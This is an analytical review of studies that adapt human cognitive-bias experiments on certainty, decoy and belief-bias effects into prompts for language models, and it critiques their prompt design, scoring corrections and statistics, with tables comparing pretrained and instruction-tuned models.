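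| 34% chance of 2,400, or 33% chance of 2,500 | 39% | 83% |
| 3,000 for certain, or 80% chance of 4,000 | 28% | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3,000, or 20% chance of 4,000 | 22% | 65% |
| Certain loss of 3,000, or 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 69% | 92% |
| 25% chance of losing 3,000, or 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 38% | 42% |

In the first pair, based on the Allais paradox, GPT-3 moved towards the riskier option when neither option was certain any longer, as people do, but its shift was 18 percentage points, compared with 65 for people. In the second, the common-ratio pair, it moved 6 points the other way. On the two loss problems, it clearly shifted in the same direction as people.

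Whether GPT-3 showed the certainty effect depends partly on the definition. Binz and Schulz describe the effect as a preference for guaranteed outcomes even when their expected value is slightly lower. GPT-3 fits that description because it gave the sure $3,000 a probability of 72%. But it also gave the 25% chance of $3,000 a probability of 78%, so certainty cannot explain why it favoured the smaller prize. The safer option was the more probable answer in all four problems involving gains, so a test that requires the majority preference to switch would find no effect.

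GPT-3 also differed from people on Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage version of the choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. Most people had ignored the first stage, but adding it raised GPT-3's probability of choosing the gamble from 28% to 67%.

For the journal version, Binz and Schulz tested whether wording mattered by combining two forms of instruction, three currencies and two sets of labels into twelve prompts. On 2,500 of the gambles, ten of the twelve prompts led to choices significantly better than chance. Binz and Schulz measured only the quality of the choices in these checks and did not repeat the tests for the six effects. Those tests still had the problem of familiar questions, even though a program generated the prompts, because the pair with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000 is among the best known in the study of decisions.

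### New syllogisms in three versions

Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new questions based on the old designs instead of reusing published ones. Their study covered three kinds of reasoning problem, including the card task, but the syllogisms are the closest to the 1983 experiments. The syllogisms came in twelve groups of four. In each group, two had believable conclusions and two had unbelievable ones, with one valid and one invalid argument in each pair. All four used the same three categories, so a model's reaction to a particular word should not favour one type of argument. The researchers also made a third version by replacing the categories with invented words.

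The believable arguments about gems show how small the difference between valid and invalid can be:

- All diamonds are gems; some diamonds are transparent; therefore some gems are transparent. (Valid)
- All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; therefore some diamonds are transparent. (Invalid)

Evans and colleagues had given every conclusion the form "Some … are not …", but Dasgupta and colleagues avoided this form because negation complicates the behaviour of both people and models. Their change brought back a problem that the 1983 design had removed, called conversion, in which someone reads "All diamonds are gems" as "All gems are diamonds". A person who misreads the premise this way can validly reach the conclusion of the second argument, so some of the apparent belief bias on these items could come from misread premises.

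To score an answer, the researchers did not ask the model to write one. They calculated how probable it made each of two continuations, "The argument is valid." and "The argument is invalid." A model may favour one of these sentences whatever the question, so they subtracted a baseline:

score of an answer = P(answer | instructions and question) − P(answer | instructions alone).

Suppose the probability of "valid" is 0.70 after the instructions alone and 0.65 once the question is added, while "invalid" rises from 0.30 to 0.35. Under the corrected score, the model's answer is "invalid", even though "valid" is still the more probable continuation. When the researchers later used uncorrected probabilities, several models answered "valid" to every argument. The models whose answers did vary still accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones.

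In the 2022 experiment, when the prompt contained no worked examples, Chinchilla called most arguments with believable conclusions valid and most with unbelievable conclusions invalid, largely regardless of whether they were logically valid. It also called most of the arguments with invented words valid.

### The final results beside human data

The 2022 study had no new human participants. Its journal version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), added 985 people from the United Kingdom, who took part online in 2023. Each person judged only one syllogism, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Participants also rated how believable the conclusions were. Their ratings agreed with the researchers' intuitions, and conclusions with invented words were rated between the believable and unbelievable ones.

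The journal version tested five models. Chinchilla and two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, called M and L, were pretrained only. Flan-PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2-L, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct were instruction-tuned. Each model answered 48 questions with believable conclusions and 48 with unbelievable ones, half of them valid. People and all five models were significantly more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted.

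Accuracy rates for three of the models can be calculated from the statistical tables in the revised preprint by Dasgupta and colleagues. A model that relied only on belief would score 100% when logic and belief agree and 0% when they conflict. The effects of belief and logic below are differences in acceptance rates, as in the 1983 results.

| Model | Correct when logic and belief agree | Correct when they conflict | Effect of belief, in points | Effect of logic, in points |
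|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 31 | 19 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 58 | 13 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 42 | 42 |

In the first 1983 experiment, the effects were 65 points for belief and 19 for logic, but the arguments and instructions were different, so only the direction of the effects is comparable. Flan-PaLM 2 was the most accurate of the three models, but belief affected it more than it affected Chinchilla, so higher accuracy does not guarantee a smaller bias.

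Lampinen and colleagues also looked for an interaction that psychologists had studied since 1983, in which an argument's validity makes more difference to whether its conclusion is accepted when the conclusion is unbelievable. They found it in people, PaLM 2-L, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, but not in Chinchilla or PaLM 2-M. Dube and colleagues' objection to comparing acceptance rates applies to these results too.

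Arguments that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models. When human accuracy on an argument was 10 percentage points higher, average model accuracy was about 5 points higher, after controlling for validity and believability. Models also favored one answer over the other less strongly on arguments that people took longer to judge, though this relationship was only just statistically significant.

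The format of the task also affected the results. Five solved examples slightly reduced belief bias in Chinchilla. When it instead had to choose the correct conclusion from all the possible ones, it did far better than chance and showed relatively little bias. In a simpler task, such as completing "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are …", belief strongly affected Chinchilla's answers in 2022. The researchers later added instructions and showed both possible answers, so that people and models would see the same question. The effect was then no longer significant, but they warn that these changes mean the earlier and later results are not directly comparable.

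### What invented words add

The four types of argument in the 1983 design show how much people's responses differ between believable and unbelievable conclusions, but they don't include a neutral baseline. Arguments with invented words provide one. Suppose people accept 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. If they accept 20% of the same arguments in invented words, most of the gap comes from people accepting arguments because the conclusions are believable. If they accept 80%, most of it comes from people rejecting arguments because the conclusions are unbelievable.

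That interpretation assumes that changing the words removes only belief. A language model usually processes an invented word as a string of fragments that rarely or never appeared together in its training data. If it then judges the argument badly, the cause may be the unfamiliar combination of fragments instead of the absence of belief. Testing arguments that use real words but have conclusions people find neither believable nor unbelievable would help separate these explanations.

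When the arguments used invented words, the PaLM models still distinguished valid from invalid ones fairly well, but Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 had a strong tendency to call them all valid. For those two models, the invented-word baseline mostly reflects a default answer of "valid". Acceptance is already so high that a believable conclusion can't raise it much further, so a comparison with this baseline could miss a bias towards believable conclusions or exaggerate a bias against unbelievable ones.

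### The comparison still missing

Chinchilla's results show that belief bias can appear in a model without instruction tuning, but not whether tuning would strengthen or weaken it. The 2022 study did not compare a model with its tuned version. The journal version compared PaLM 2-L with Flan-PaLM 2, and the two performed similarly overall. Binz and Schulz compared GPT-3 models of different sizes, not the same model before and after tuning. They also called their main model only "Davinci", a name OpenAI used for the pretrained model and, with added labels, for tuned successors.

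Neither of the 2022 studies tested the decoy effect, and nobody had yet compared pretrained and tuned versions of the same models on all three biases. Itzhak and colleagues set out to do this in 2023, using Dasgupta and colleagues' syllogisms to test belief bias.

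## Rewriting the three experiments as prompts

For most of their test, Itzhak and colleagues wrote templates, which are prompts with gaps for numbers and names. They chose values for the gaps and generated a prompt for each combination. For each bias, they made a treatment set and a control set. The counts in their 2024 journal version add up to 7,800 prompts.

| Test | Templates | Range of values | Control prompts | Treatment prompts |
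|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 3, with variants | $2,400 to $5,000 | 336 | 504 |
| Decoy effect, frying pans | 4 | $9.99 to $179.99 | 96 | 1,152 |
| Decoy effect, phones | 4 | $100 to $900 | 120 | 1,440 |
| Decoy effect, cars | 4 | $5,000 to $35,000 | 120 | 1,440 |
| Decoy effect, real estate | 4 | $80,000 to $500,000 | 96 | 1,152 |
| Belief bias | 7 | None | 672 | 672 |

The lottery prompts are the closest to their original experiment. The product prompts keep the structure of the 1982 beer question but change the goods and prices. Itzhak and colleagues used syllogisms that Dasgupta and colleagues had written in 2022. These have different logical forms from the 1983 syllogisms.

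### Lotteries with the original numbers

The lottery example in the study uses the amounts and chances from Kahneman and Tversky's Problems 3 and 4.

| | Question for people, 1979 | Prompt for language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 3,000 pounds for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | $3,000 with certainty, or an 80% chance of $4,000 and a 20% chance of $0 |
| Control | 25% chance of 3,000 pounds, or 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 and 75% chance of $0, or 20% chance of $4,000 and 80% chance of $0 |

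The Israeli pounds became dollars in the prompt. In 1979, 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for a typical family, but the prize has no comparable meaning for a language model. Kahneman and Tversky also told people that there was no correct answer, whereas the prompt in the example only asks for a choice. A model may therefore treat the question as arithmetic. Itzhak and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes did, replying that it first had to calculate which option was worth more.

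The variants of the lottery templates state the chances in different ways, for example as probabilities or as percentages. This is useful because the presentation affects how often people switch between the two problems.

The example does not match the text's description of the design. According to Itzhak and colleagues, the treatment turns the option with the lower expected value into a sure sum with the same expected value. In the example, that option is a 25% chance of $3,000, worth $750 in expectation, but the treatment replaces it with a sure $3,000, four times as much. The expected value of the other option also quadruples, from $800 to $3,200. An appendix to the first version of the study instead describes the gap between the two probabilities as constant, but in the example it is 5 percentage points in the control and 20 in the treatment.

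A test that followed the description in the text would count ordinary caution as a bias. Its treatment would offer a sure $750 or a 20% chance of $4,000. Suppose a slightly cautious woman has a utility of x^0.9 for a sum x. She values the sure $750 at 387, the 20% chance of $4,000 at 349 and the 25% chance of $3,000 at 337. In the control she would choose the chance of $4,000 over the chance of $3,000, and in the treatment she would choose the sure $750 over the chance of $4,000. Both choices follow expected utility theory. The example in the study avoids this problem because the two winning chances have the same ratio, 4 to 5, in both sets, so anyone who switches between them violates the independence axiom.

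Itzhak and colleagues also treat the option with the higher expected value as the rational one. They write that people in the control condition, most of whom choose the 20% chance of $4,000, tend to choose rationally. Which of the four possible pairs of answers count as rational depends on which of the two norms is used.

| Choice in the treatment | Choice in the control | Choices with the lower expected value | Independence |
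|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $3,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | Two | Satisfied |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | None | Satisfied |
| Sure $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | One | Violated, as in the certainty effect |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | One | Violated in the opposite direction |

Comparing treatment with control detects only the switches in the last two rows. A model that always took the $3,000 would choose the lower expected value every time, but its answers would not differ between the two sets. The lottery items therefore test whether a model's choices satisfy independence, not whether they maximise expected value.

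Even if a model clearly switched its choice between the two prompts, the reason would be unclear. In the treatment prompt, $0 appears in the gamble but not in the sure option, while in the control prompt it appears in both. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher argued that people avoid the chance of getting nothing rather than seek certainty, and these prompts cannot show which explanation is right. A language model might even react to the characters "$0" themselves. To find out, an experimenter could add lotteries in which neither option is certain but only one can pay nothing.

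The first version of the study included one test without a sure option, modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's Problems 7 and 8. Itzhak and colleagues gave both options the same expected value. They kept the prizes and the ratio of the chances the same across conditions, but lowered the chances from above 10% in the control to below 1% in the treatment. A model whose choice changes between the two conditions is responding to something other than certainty, which makes this test a useful comparison for the main one.

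The lottery sets also differ in size, with 336 control prompts and 504 treatment prompts, so they cannot match one to one. If a particular prize or template makes up a larger share of one set, that could account for part of the difference in results. The sets may also mix two kinds of problem, since the lowest prize, $2,400, is the sure sum in Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais paradox.

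### Phones and houses instead of beer

The product example is very similar to the 1982 beer question in which the more expensive beer was the target.

| | Beer, 1982 | Phones, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | $1.80, quality 50 | $130, quality 40 |
| Target | $2.60, quality 70 | $350, quality 60 |
| Decoy | $3.00, quality 70 | $438, quality 60 |
| Meaning of the quality figure | Average rating out of 100 in a blind taste test | Not stated |

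In both cases the decoy costs more than the target for the same quality, but still has higher quality than the competitor. Itzhak and colleagues made each decoy 25% or 50% more expensive than its target, 10 to 20 quality points worse, or both. The $438 phone, for example, costs 25% more than the $350 one. The 1982 beer decoys were at most 22% more expensive than their targets, so some of the new decoys are easier to recognise as inferior.

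Cars are the only one of the six product classes from the 1982 experiment that the prompts keep. The students compared cars by ride quality and fuel economy, but the prompts give all four products a price and a quality rating, as the experiment did only for beer. The test therefore covers four price ranges but only one kind of trade-off. This matters because the size of the effect in people varied widely between product classes. The prompts also give every attribute as a number, the format in which the human effect is strongest, so a positive result would not show that a model responds to decoys in richer descriptions.

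Itzhak and colleagues took prices from US store websites and, according to the first version of the study, got some by prompting a language model. They chose the products once, without trial and error. This precaution is useful because a researcher who tries many products and keeps the ones that show the effect will exaggerate it.

A proper decoy must be worse than the target but not worse than the competitor, and fixed changes in price and quality do not guarantee this. Suppose the target is a $130 phone and the decoy has the same quality but costs 50% more, or $195. The decoy is still cheaper than a $350 competitor, but if the competitor costs $180 and has higher quality, the decoy is worse than both original phones.

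A similar problem can occur when the target is the more expensive phone. Suppose it costs $350 and has a quality of 80, while the competitor costs $130 and has a quality of 70. A $350 decoy with a quality of 70 costs more than the competitor and is no better. To avoid this, the drop in quality from the target to the decoy has to be smaller than the drop from the target to the competitor. According to the description of the data, both drops are between 10 and 20 points, so some combinations could fail. Anyone who reuses the prompts should check each set of three phones.

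In the first version, Itzhak and colleagues also named the decoys differently from Huber and colleagues. In 1982, a range decoy was worse than the target on the target's weaker attribute, which was price for the $2.60 beer and quality for the $1.80 beer. Itzhak and colleagues define a range decoy as more expensive than the target with the same quality, and a frequency decoy as equally expensive with lower quality, whichever option is the target. When the target is the cheaper option, these definitions reverse the 1982 names. The error affects one of their comparisons with people. For cheaper real estate, the instruction-tuned model Flan-T5 responded most to what they call the frequency decoy, and they report this as the opposite of the human pattern. By the 1982 definitions it was a range decoy, the kind that also worked best on students.

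The example control prompt also seems to contain a mistake, since it mentions "three phone brands" but lists only two in both the first version and the journal version. The error may be only in the example, which also has a quality rating of 40, below the range of 60 to 90 that Itzhak and colleagues give for their data. But if the actual control prompts had the same opening, they would differ from the treatment prompts in a second way, because an option would seem to be missing. An opening such as "Here are some phone brands" would be accurate in both sets of prompts.

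### The order of the options

Some models tend to choose whatever comes first or last, so Itzhak and colleagues used every possible order of the options. The two options in a control prompt can be ordered in two ways, and the three in a treatment prompt in six. This helps explain why each product has 12 times as many treatment prompts as control prompts. Fifteen pairs of phones in four templates and two orders would make 120 control prompts. If each pair also had four possible decoys and six orders, there would be 1,440 treatment prompts. The same calculation with 12 pairs gives the counts for frying pans and real estate.

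Presenting the options in every order cancels out a preference for position only if both sets have the same number of options. In the lottery test, a model that always picked the last option would choose the safer lottery half the time in both sets, so the test would correctly show no certainty effect. In the product test, the target comes last in half of the control prompts but only a third of the treatment prompts. The same model would therefore choose the target 17 percentage points less often in the treatment prompts, even if prices and qualities had no influence on its answers. Itzhak and colleagues report in the first version that the pretrained GPT-3 model chose the last product in at least 97% of the prompts in each set.

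Comparing two sets of options with opposite decoys, as many later human experiments do, would solve this problem. One set would contain a decoy for the cheaper option and the other a decoy for the more expensive one. Both sets would have three options, so a model that responded only to position would choose each option as often in one set as in the other. The necessary prompts already exist, because Itzhak and colleagues made decoys for both options. A researcher would still need the two-option prompts to test regularity.

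Mixing the order does not help if a model strongly prefers one product. Huber, Payne and Puto advised experimenters to use a target and a competitor that divide people about evenly, but prices from a shop's website may not divide a model's answers that way. If the model always chooses the target when there are two options, a decoy cannot make it choose the target more often. An experimenter could run the control prompts first and then adjust the prices, but different models would then get different questions.

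### Syllogisms with real and invented categories

The belief-bias prompts use a different form of argument, different instructions and a different comparison from the original experiment. The table shows an invalid argument with a believable conclusion from each version.

| | Students, 1983 | Language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. |
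| Conclusion | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | Some diamonds are transparent. |
| Instruction | Assume the passage is true, and answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily follows | Determine whether the argument is logically valid |
| Comparison | Arguments with unbelievable conclusions | The same arguments with invented words |

Dasgupta and colleagues had written 48 arguments in 12 groups of four. With seven templates and both orders of the premises, these would make 672 prompts, which is the size of the treatment set. The control prompts are the same arguments with invented words, so each treatment prompt can have an exact counterpart. The treatment set has 168 prompts for each of the four combinations of valid or invalid arguments and believable or unbelievable conclusions.

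The new instruction leaves out the explanation that students received in 1983. In everyday English, a valid point is a reasonable one. A model whose answers reflected this meaning would tend to approve believable conclusions without making a logical mistake. The word "logically" makes this reading less likely, and an instruction like the one from 1983 would make it less likely still.

The example about diamonds also allows conversion, which Evans and colleagues designed their premises to prevent. Someone who misreads "All diamonds are gems" as "All gems are diamonds" can validly conclude that some diamonds are transparent, and the experimenter may wrongly attribute that answer to belief.

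This mistake is possible throughout the set. The revised preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), lists one valid argument from each of the 12 groups, and each of these arguments has a premise that begins with "All".

The control argument has the same form, so converting "All zint are thade" makes its conclusion follow too. The two errors probably do not cancel out, because people are unlikely to convert both premises equally often. Most people know that rubies are gems, which should stop them from reading the first premise as "All gems are diamonds". They know nothing about zint and thade that would prevent the same mistake. They may therefore wrongly accept arguments with invented words more often, for reasons unrelated to whether the conclusion is believable.

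Extra errors in the control would hide part of the bias towards accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and would make the bias towards rejecting those with unbelievable conclusions look larger than it is. Language models may not misread premises as people do, but the materials cannot rule this out. An experimenter could rule it out by replacing the "All" premises with premises beginning with "No" or "Some", although this would bring back the negative conclusions that Dasgupta and colleagues wanted to avoid.

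Invented words also remove any beliefs about the premises. A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, so a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion usually has an unbelievable premise too. If a model rejects such an argument, it may be reacting to the premise. The 1983 arguments had the same problem, but the instructions told students to assume that everything in the passage was true.

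Repeating the belief test exactly requires the original data. Itzhak and colleagues say in their code repository that its belief-bias data recreates Dasgupta and colleagues' set and is not the data behind the published results. A rerun from the repository tests similar arguments, so a small difference in the results could come from the materials.

### New wording and realistic values

Anyone who turns a human experiment into prompts first has to decide which norm the experiment tests, because the norm determines what can safely change. They then have to decide how far to depart from the original wording. Famous questions may be in a model's training data, but new ones may fall outside the conditions in which people show the effect. Itzhak and colleagues used new templates and values, but they acknowledge that training data could still contain material about these biases. The risk is probably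 greatest for the lotteries, because the pair with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000 is so well known.

An experimenter can change the lottery numbers without changing the problem. Prizes of $3,600 and $4,800, for example, have the same ratio as the original prizes. The first choice could be between $3,600 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,800, and the second between a 20% chance of $3,600 and a 16% chance of $4,800. The ratio of the chances would be the same in both choices, so switching between the safer and riskier options would still violate independence. The sure sum would also still be 0.94 times the gamble's expected value, which is within the narrow range where prospect theory predicts the certainty effect.

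The syllogisms were new in 2022, but that protects the test only until they appear in training data. Lampinen and colleagues use the diamond argument as an example in their preprint and give the correct answer below it, so a model trained on a later copy of the web could have seen both. Invented words are easier to replace, since an experimenter can make up a new set for each test.

Realistic values make a question resemble the choices people ask models about, but they also let outside knowledge affect the answer. A model may assume that a $130 phone is old or unreliable, whatever quality rating the prompt gives. The phone example limits this problem by using labels such as "Brand 1" instead of real names. The same price pairs appear in the control and the treatment, so a suspicion of cheap phones should affect both. However, it could still make the model's preference too strong for a decoy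 to change.

Some later tests vary the situation more than the numbers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) combines the 2023 lottery and syllogism sets with another group's tests of 30 different biases. Each of those 30 biases has 200 management scenarios from 25 industries, with five variations of each. In one scenario, the model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must decide how much equipment to assign to a new testing procedure. The control asks for a percentage, and the treatment first asks whether the manager intends to assign more than 74%. Results from such varied scenarios are less likely to depend on one setting than results from the 2023 product prompts, which are all simple shopping questions.

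### Many prompts in place of many people

Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people about one pair of lotteries, while Itzhak and colleagues put hundreds of lottery questions to each model. If 80% of people take the sure 3,000, the percentage reflects differences between people answering the same question, whereas a model that takes the sure sum in 80% of the prompts gives answers that depend on the prizes, the wording or the order of the options.

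Varying the prompts can therefore show whether an effect persists when the wording, product or price changes. Human experiments with only a few questions often leave this uncertain. For example, Huber and colleagues found little effect for lotteries in 1982, but they used only one pair of lotteries and four decoys. With thousands of prompts, a researcher can look for the prices or phrasings at which an effect appears.

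Testing a model on many prompts can also reveal whether it is inconsistent. If the product sets have the structure that their sizes suggest, each control prompt has 12 counterparts in the treatment set, which contain the same two products in the same relative order plus one of four decoys in one of three positions. If a model that always gives its most probable answer picks the competitor in the control prompt and the target in one of these counterparts, its probability of choosing the target has risen from 0 to 1, which violates regularity for that pair. A comparison between two groups of people cannot identify an inconsistent person in this way. But averaging over each set of prompts loses this information, because switches towards the target and away from it can cancel out.

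Adding prompts does not always add much evidence. If the 1,440 phone prompts come from 15 pairs of phones, each pair appears in 96 of them. Itzhak and colleagues measured statistical significance with Student's t-test, which in its standard form assumes that the prompts are independent. In the extreme case, where a model's answer depends only on the pair, there are only 15 independent observations, and the test would make the uncertainty in the treatment average look about ten times smaller than it is. The same problem affects the syllogisms, where each group of 168 treatment prompts comes from only 12 arguments. Lampinen and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between items, which suits this kind of data better.

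Adding more prompts cannot replace the differences between people. Researchers can use a random sample of students to estimate how the population they come from would answer, but results from a sample of prompts generalize only to similar prompts given to the same model. Making the model's answers more random does not solve this, because repeated answers then show the model's uncertainty about a question, not how other respondents would answer.

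Even models with almost identical training can give different results. In their 2025 study, Itzhak and colleagues trained the pretrained model OLMo three times on the same instructions. They changed only the random seed, a number that affects the starting values of the weights being trained and the order of the training examples. They gave all three versions the same lottery prompts and calculated how much more often each chose the safer option in the treatment than in the control. The differences were −15, −2 and +16 percentage points, so one version showed a certainty effect and another showed the reverse. Using more prompts would have given a more precise figure for each version, but measuring how much the versions differed required training the model more than once.

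## Getting a choice from a model, scoring it, and what the scores showed

Before scoring a model, an experimenter has to decide what counts as its choice. Instruction-tuned models usually write something like "Option 1" or "Brand 2", so Itzhak and colleagues read the choice from that text. They took the most probable token at each step, which gives the same answer every time. They left out unclear answers, which made up less than 5% of the largest Flan-T5 model's answers about lotteries. Pretrained models tended to respond with more questions, so for these the researchers calculated the probability of each possible answer as a continuation of the prompt, and took the answer with the highest corrected probability as the choice.

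### Correcting for answers that are probable anyway

A language model can give an answer a low probability because people rarely word it that way. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Surface Form Competition* with a question about the most populous nation in North America. Offered "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because most of the probability for the right answer goes to more common names for the United States.

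Their correction, called domain conditional pointwise mutual information or DC-PMI, compares an answer's probability after the whole question with its probability after a short piece of neutral text:

corrected score = P(answer | whole question) / P(answer | neutral text).

In one of their examples, a model has to complete "The bar closed because", and the neutral text is "because". The corrected score of the ending "it was 3am" is its probability after "The bar closed because" divided by its probability after "because" alone. Itzhak and colleagues used "Answer:" as their neutral text. The invented figures below show how the correction can change a choice.

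| | "Option 1" | "Option 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after "Answer:" alone | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability after the whole question | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Corrected score | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The correction changes the model's choice from Option 2 to Option 1, because the question doubled Option 1's probability. Dasgupta and colleagues subtracted the baseline from their syllogism probabilities instead of dividing by it. Their method would give Option 2 here, since its probability rose by 0.15 and Option 1's by only 0.10.

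Holtzman and colleagues could compare methods by accuracy because their questions had right answers. With the largest GPT-3 model, using DC-PMI instead of taking the most probable answer raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 74% to 63% on an easier set. When a model chooses between two phones, there is no right answer, so accuracy cannot show which method best identifies its choice.

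The correction might create a preference that the model does not have. In the published phone example, the labels follow the order of the list, so the last of three phones is "Brand 3". Suppose that after "Answer:" alone, the labels "Brand 1", "Brand 2" and "Brand 3" have probabilities of 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. A model with no preference might give each label a probability of 0.3 after the whole question. The corrected scores would then be 100, 150 and 300, and the experimenter would record Brand 3 as the choice. With only two phones, the recorded choice would be Brand 2, so the model would seem always to choose the last option.

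DaVinci, the pretrained GPT-3 model, chose the last product almost every time. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a preference for that position, and they may be right. Comparing these choices with the uncorrected probabilities would show whether the correction contributed.

### Comparing models across two methods

The study mainly compares pretrained models with tuned ones, but it also uses a different method to read the answers of each group, so a difference in scores could come from the training or the method. The prompts also differed slightly, since Mistral-Instruct received an additional instruction to answer briefly and give only its choice.

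Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods might affect the results. As a partial check, they ran small experiments applying DC-PMI to the tuned models and got results similar to those from the written answers. The tuned models' high scores are therefore unlikely to result from the use of written answers. DC-PMI could still have affected the pretrained models' low scores, because the check did not change how the researchers got choices from those models.

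Calculating probabilities also produces a choice for every prompt, even if the model has made little use of the question. An experimenter may notice when a person shrugs or picks at random, but will still record an answer from a model whose probabilities depend mostly on the labels. That answer will tend to be the same in the control and treatment prompts, so in the lottery test the model scores near zero, as does one that understands both questions and chooses consistently.

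### The bias score

For each test, Itzhak and colleagues chose a target answer and calculated

bias score = share of target answers in the treatment set − share of target answers in the control set.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the treatment moved the answers in the direction expected of people. In the lottery test, the target is the option with the smaller prize, and the treatment makes that prize certain. Of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, 80% chose the sure 3,000 and 35% chose the 25% chance of 3,000, which gives a score of 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. The target's average gain in the 1982 decoy experiment gives a score of 0.09. A score of 1 would therefore be far higher than any the original experiments found in people.

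The score does not identify the cause of a shift. Kahneman and Tversky's Problems 7 and 8 give 0.86 − 0.27 = 0.59, a higher score than the pair with the sure 3,000, even though neither problem has a certain option. A score of 0.45 is also not enough to tell whether the majority choice switched, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid's stricter test requires. The majority switches if the target's share falls from 80% to 35%, but not if it falls from 100% to 55%. A score above 0.5 always means a majority switch, because the target's share must be above half in the treatment and below half in the control.

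The table shows results for three families of models. DaVinci-002 is an instruction-tuned successor to DaVinci, and OpenAI trained DaVinci-003 with RLHF as well. T5 and Flan-T5 here have 11 billion weights, and the Mistral models have 7 billion. A dagger marks a score significantly different from zero, and a double dagger marks an average over products where only some of the products' scores were significant.

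| Model | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheap target | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci | −0.15† | −0.17† | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | −0.13† | −0.08† | 0.24† | 0.19† | 0.55† |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08‡ | 0.67† | 0.21† | 0.65† |
| T5 | 0.02 | −0.15† | 0.09† | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18† | 0.20† | 0.17† | 0.50† | 0.39† |
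| Mistral | 0.03 | −0.05† | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24‡ | −0.03‡ | 0.29† | 0.26† | 0.31† |

Every tuned model scored higher than its pretrained counterpart on certainty and on both belief scores. To test the differences, Itzhak and colleagues subtracted the pretrained model's score from the tuned model's and checked whether the result differed from zero, a method known as difference-in-differences. They found significant differences except in four cases:

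- DaVinci and DaVinci-002 on belief with valid arguments;
- DaVinci and DaVinci-002 on decoys with an expensive target;
- T5 and Flan-T5 on certainty;
- Mistral and Mistral-Instruct on decoys with a cheap target.

A significant difference was not always a rise, since Flan-T5 scored well below T5 on decoys with an expensive target.

GPT-4 needed a different prompt because it sometimes declined to choose. Itzhak and colleagues gave it one worked example before each question, and tested DaVinci-003 the same way for comparison. They used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and had no access to a pretrained version.

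| Score with one example | DaVinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy, expensive target | 0.00 | 0.38† |
| Decoy, cheap target | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Certainty | 0.43† | 0.20† |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.20† | 0.15† |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.47† | 0.41† |

Without the example, GPT-4's results were similar whenever it gave an answer. It scored lower than DaVinci-003 on certainty and belief but much higher on decoys with an expensive target. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that training on mathematical problems may have reduced its belief scores, though the two models differ in too many ways to be sure. The scores in both tables are for models from 2020 to 2023, all now several generations old.

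### Why zero is not neutral for decoys

A model that always picks the last product, or picks at random, scores 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17, because the treatment prompts list three products instead of two. DaVinci scored −0.15 and −0.17, about what a model would score if it ignored the products. The daggers beside DaVinci's scores mean only that the scores differ from zero.

If a model guesses in a fraction q of the prompts and otherwise chooses as if the decoy were absent, its score is −q/6. A model that guesses half the time scores −0.08, which is DaVinci-002's score for cheap targets. The rise from DaVinci's −0.17 could mean that tuning made the model's choices depend more on the products, without making them any more responsive to decoys.

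Zero is still the right threshold for identifying a violation of regularity. Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan explain in *Unmasking the Flaws of Triplet-Triplet Attraction Effect Measures* that a positive score means adding an option raised the target's share, which regularity forbids, while a zero or negative score is consistent with regularity. A negative score is therefore not evidence of a bias in the opposite direction. In the two tables, only Flan-T5 with cheap targets and GPT-4 with expensive ones clearly violate regularity. DaVinci-003 and Mistral-Instruct each have one positive average, but it was significant for only some products.

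One remedy is to count only choices of the target or the competitor. A model that guesses or always takes the last option splits those choices evenly between the two, with or without a decoy, so the difference is zero. But this measure tests a stricter condition, independence from irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that the decoy effect robustly changes this ratio in people.

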